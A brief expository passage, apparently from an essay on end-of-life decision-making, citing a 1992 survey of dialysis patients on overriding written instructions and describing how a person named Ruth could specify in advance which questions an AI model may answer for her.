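People also differ in how they want others to fill those gaps. Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients how much freedom doctors and relatives should have to override their written instructions if that seemed best for the patient. Of these patients, 39% would give them none and 31% would give them complete freedom. Ruth can say in advance which questions a model may answer for her, which should go to her sister, and which she would rather leave open.
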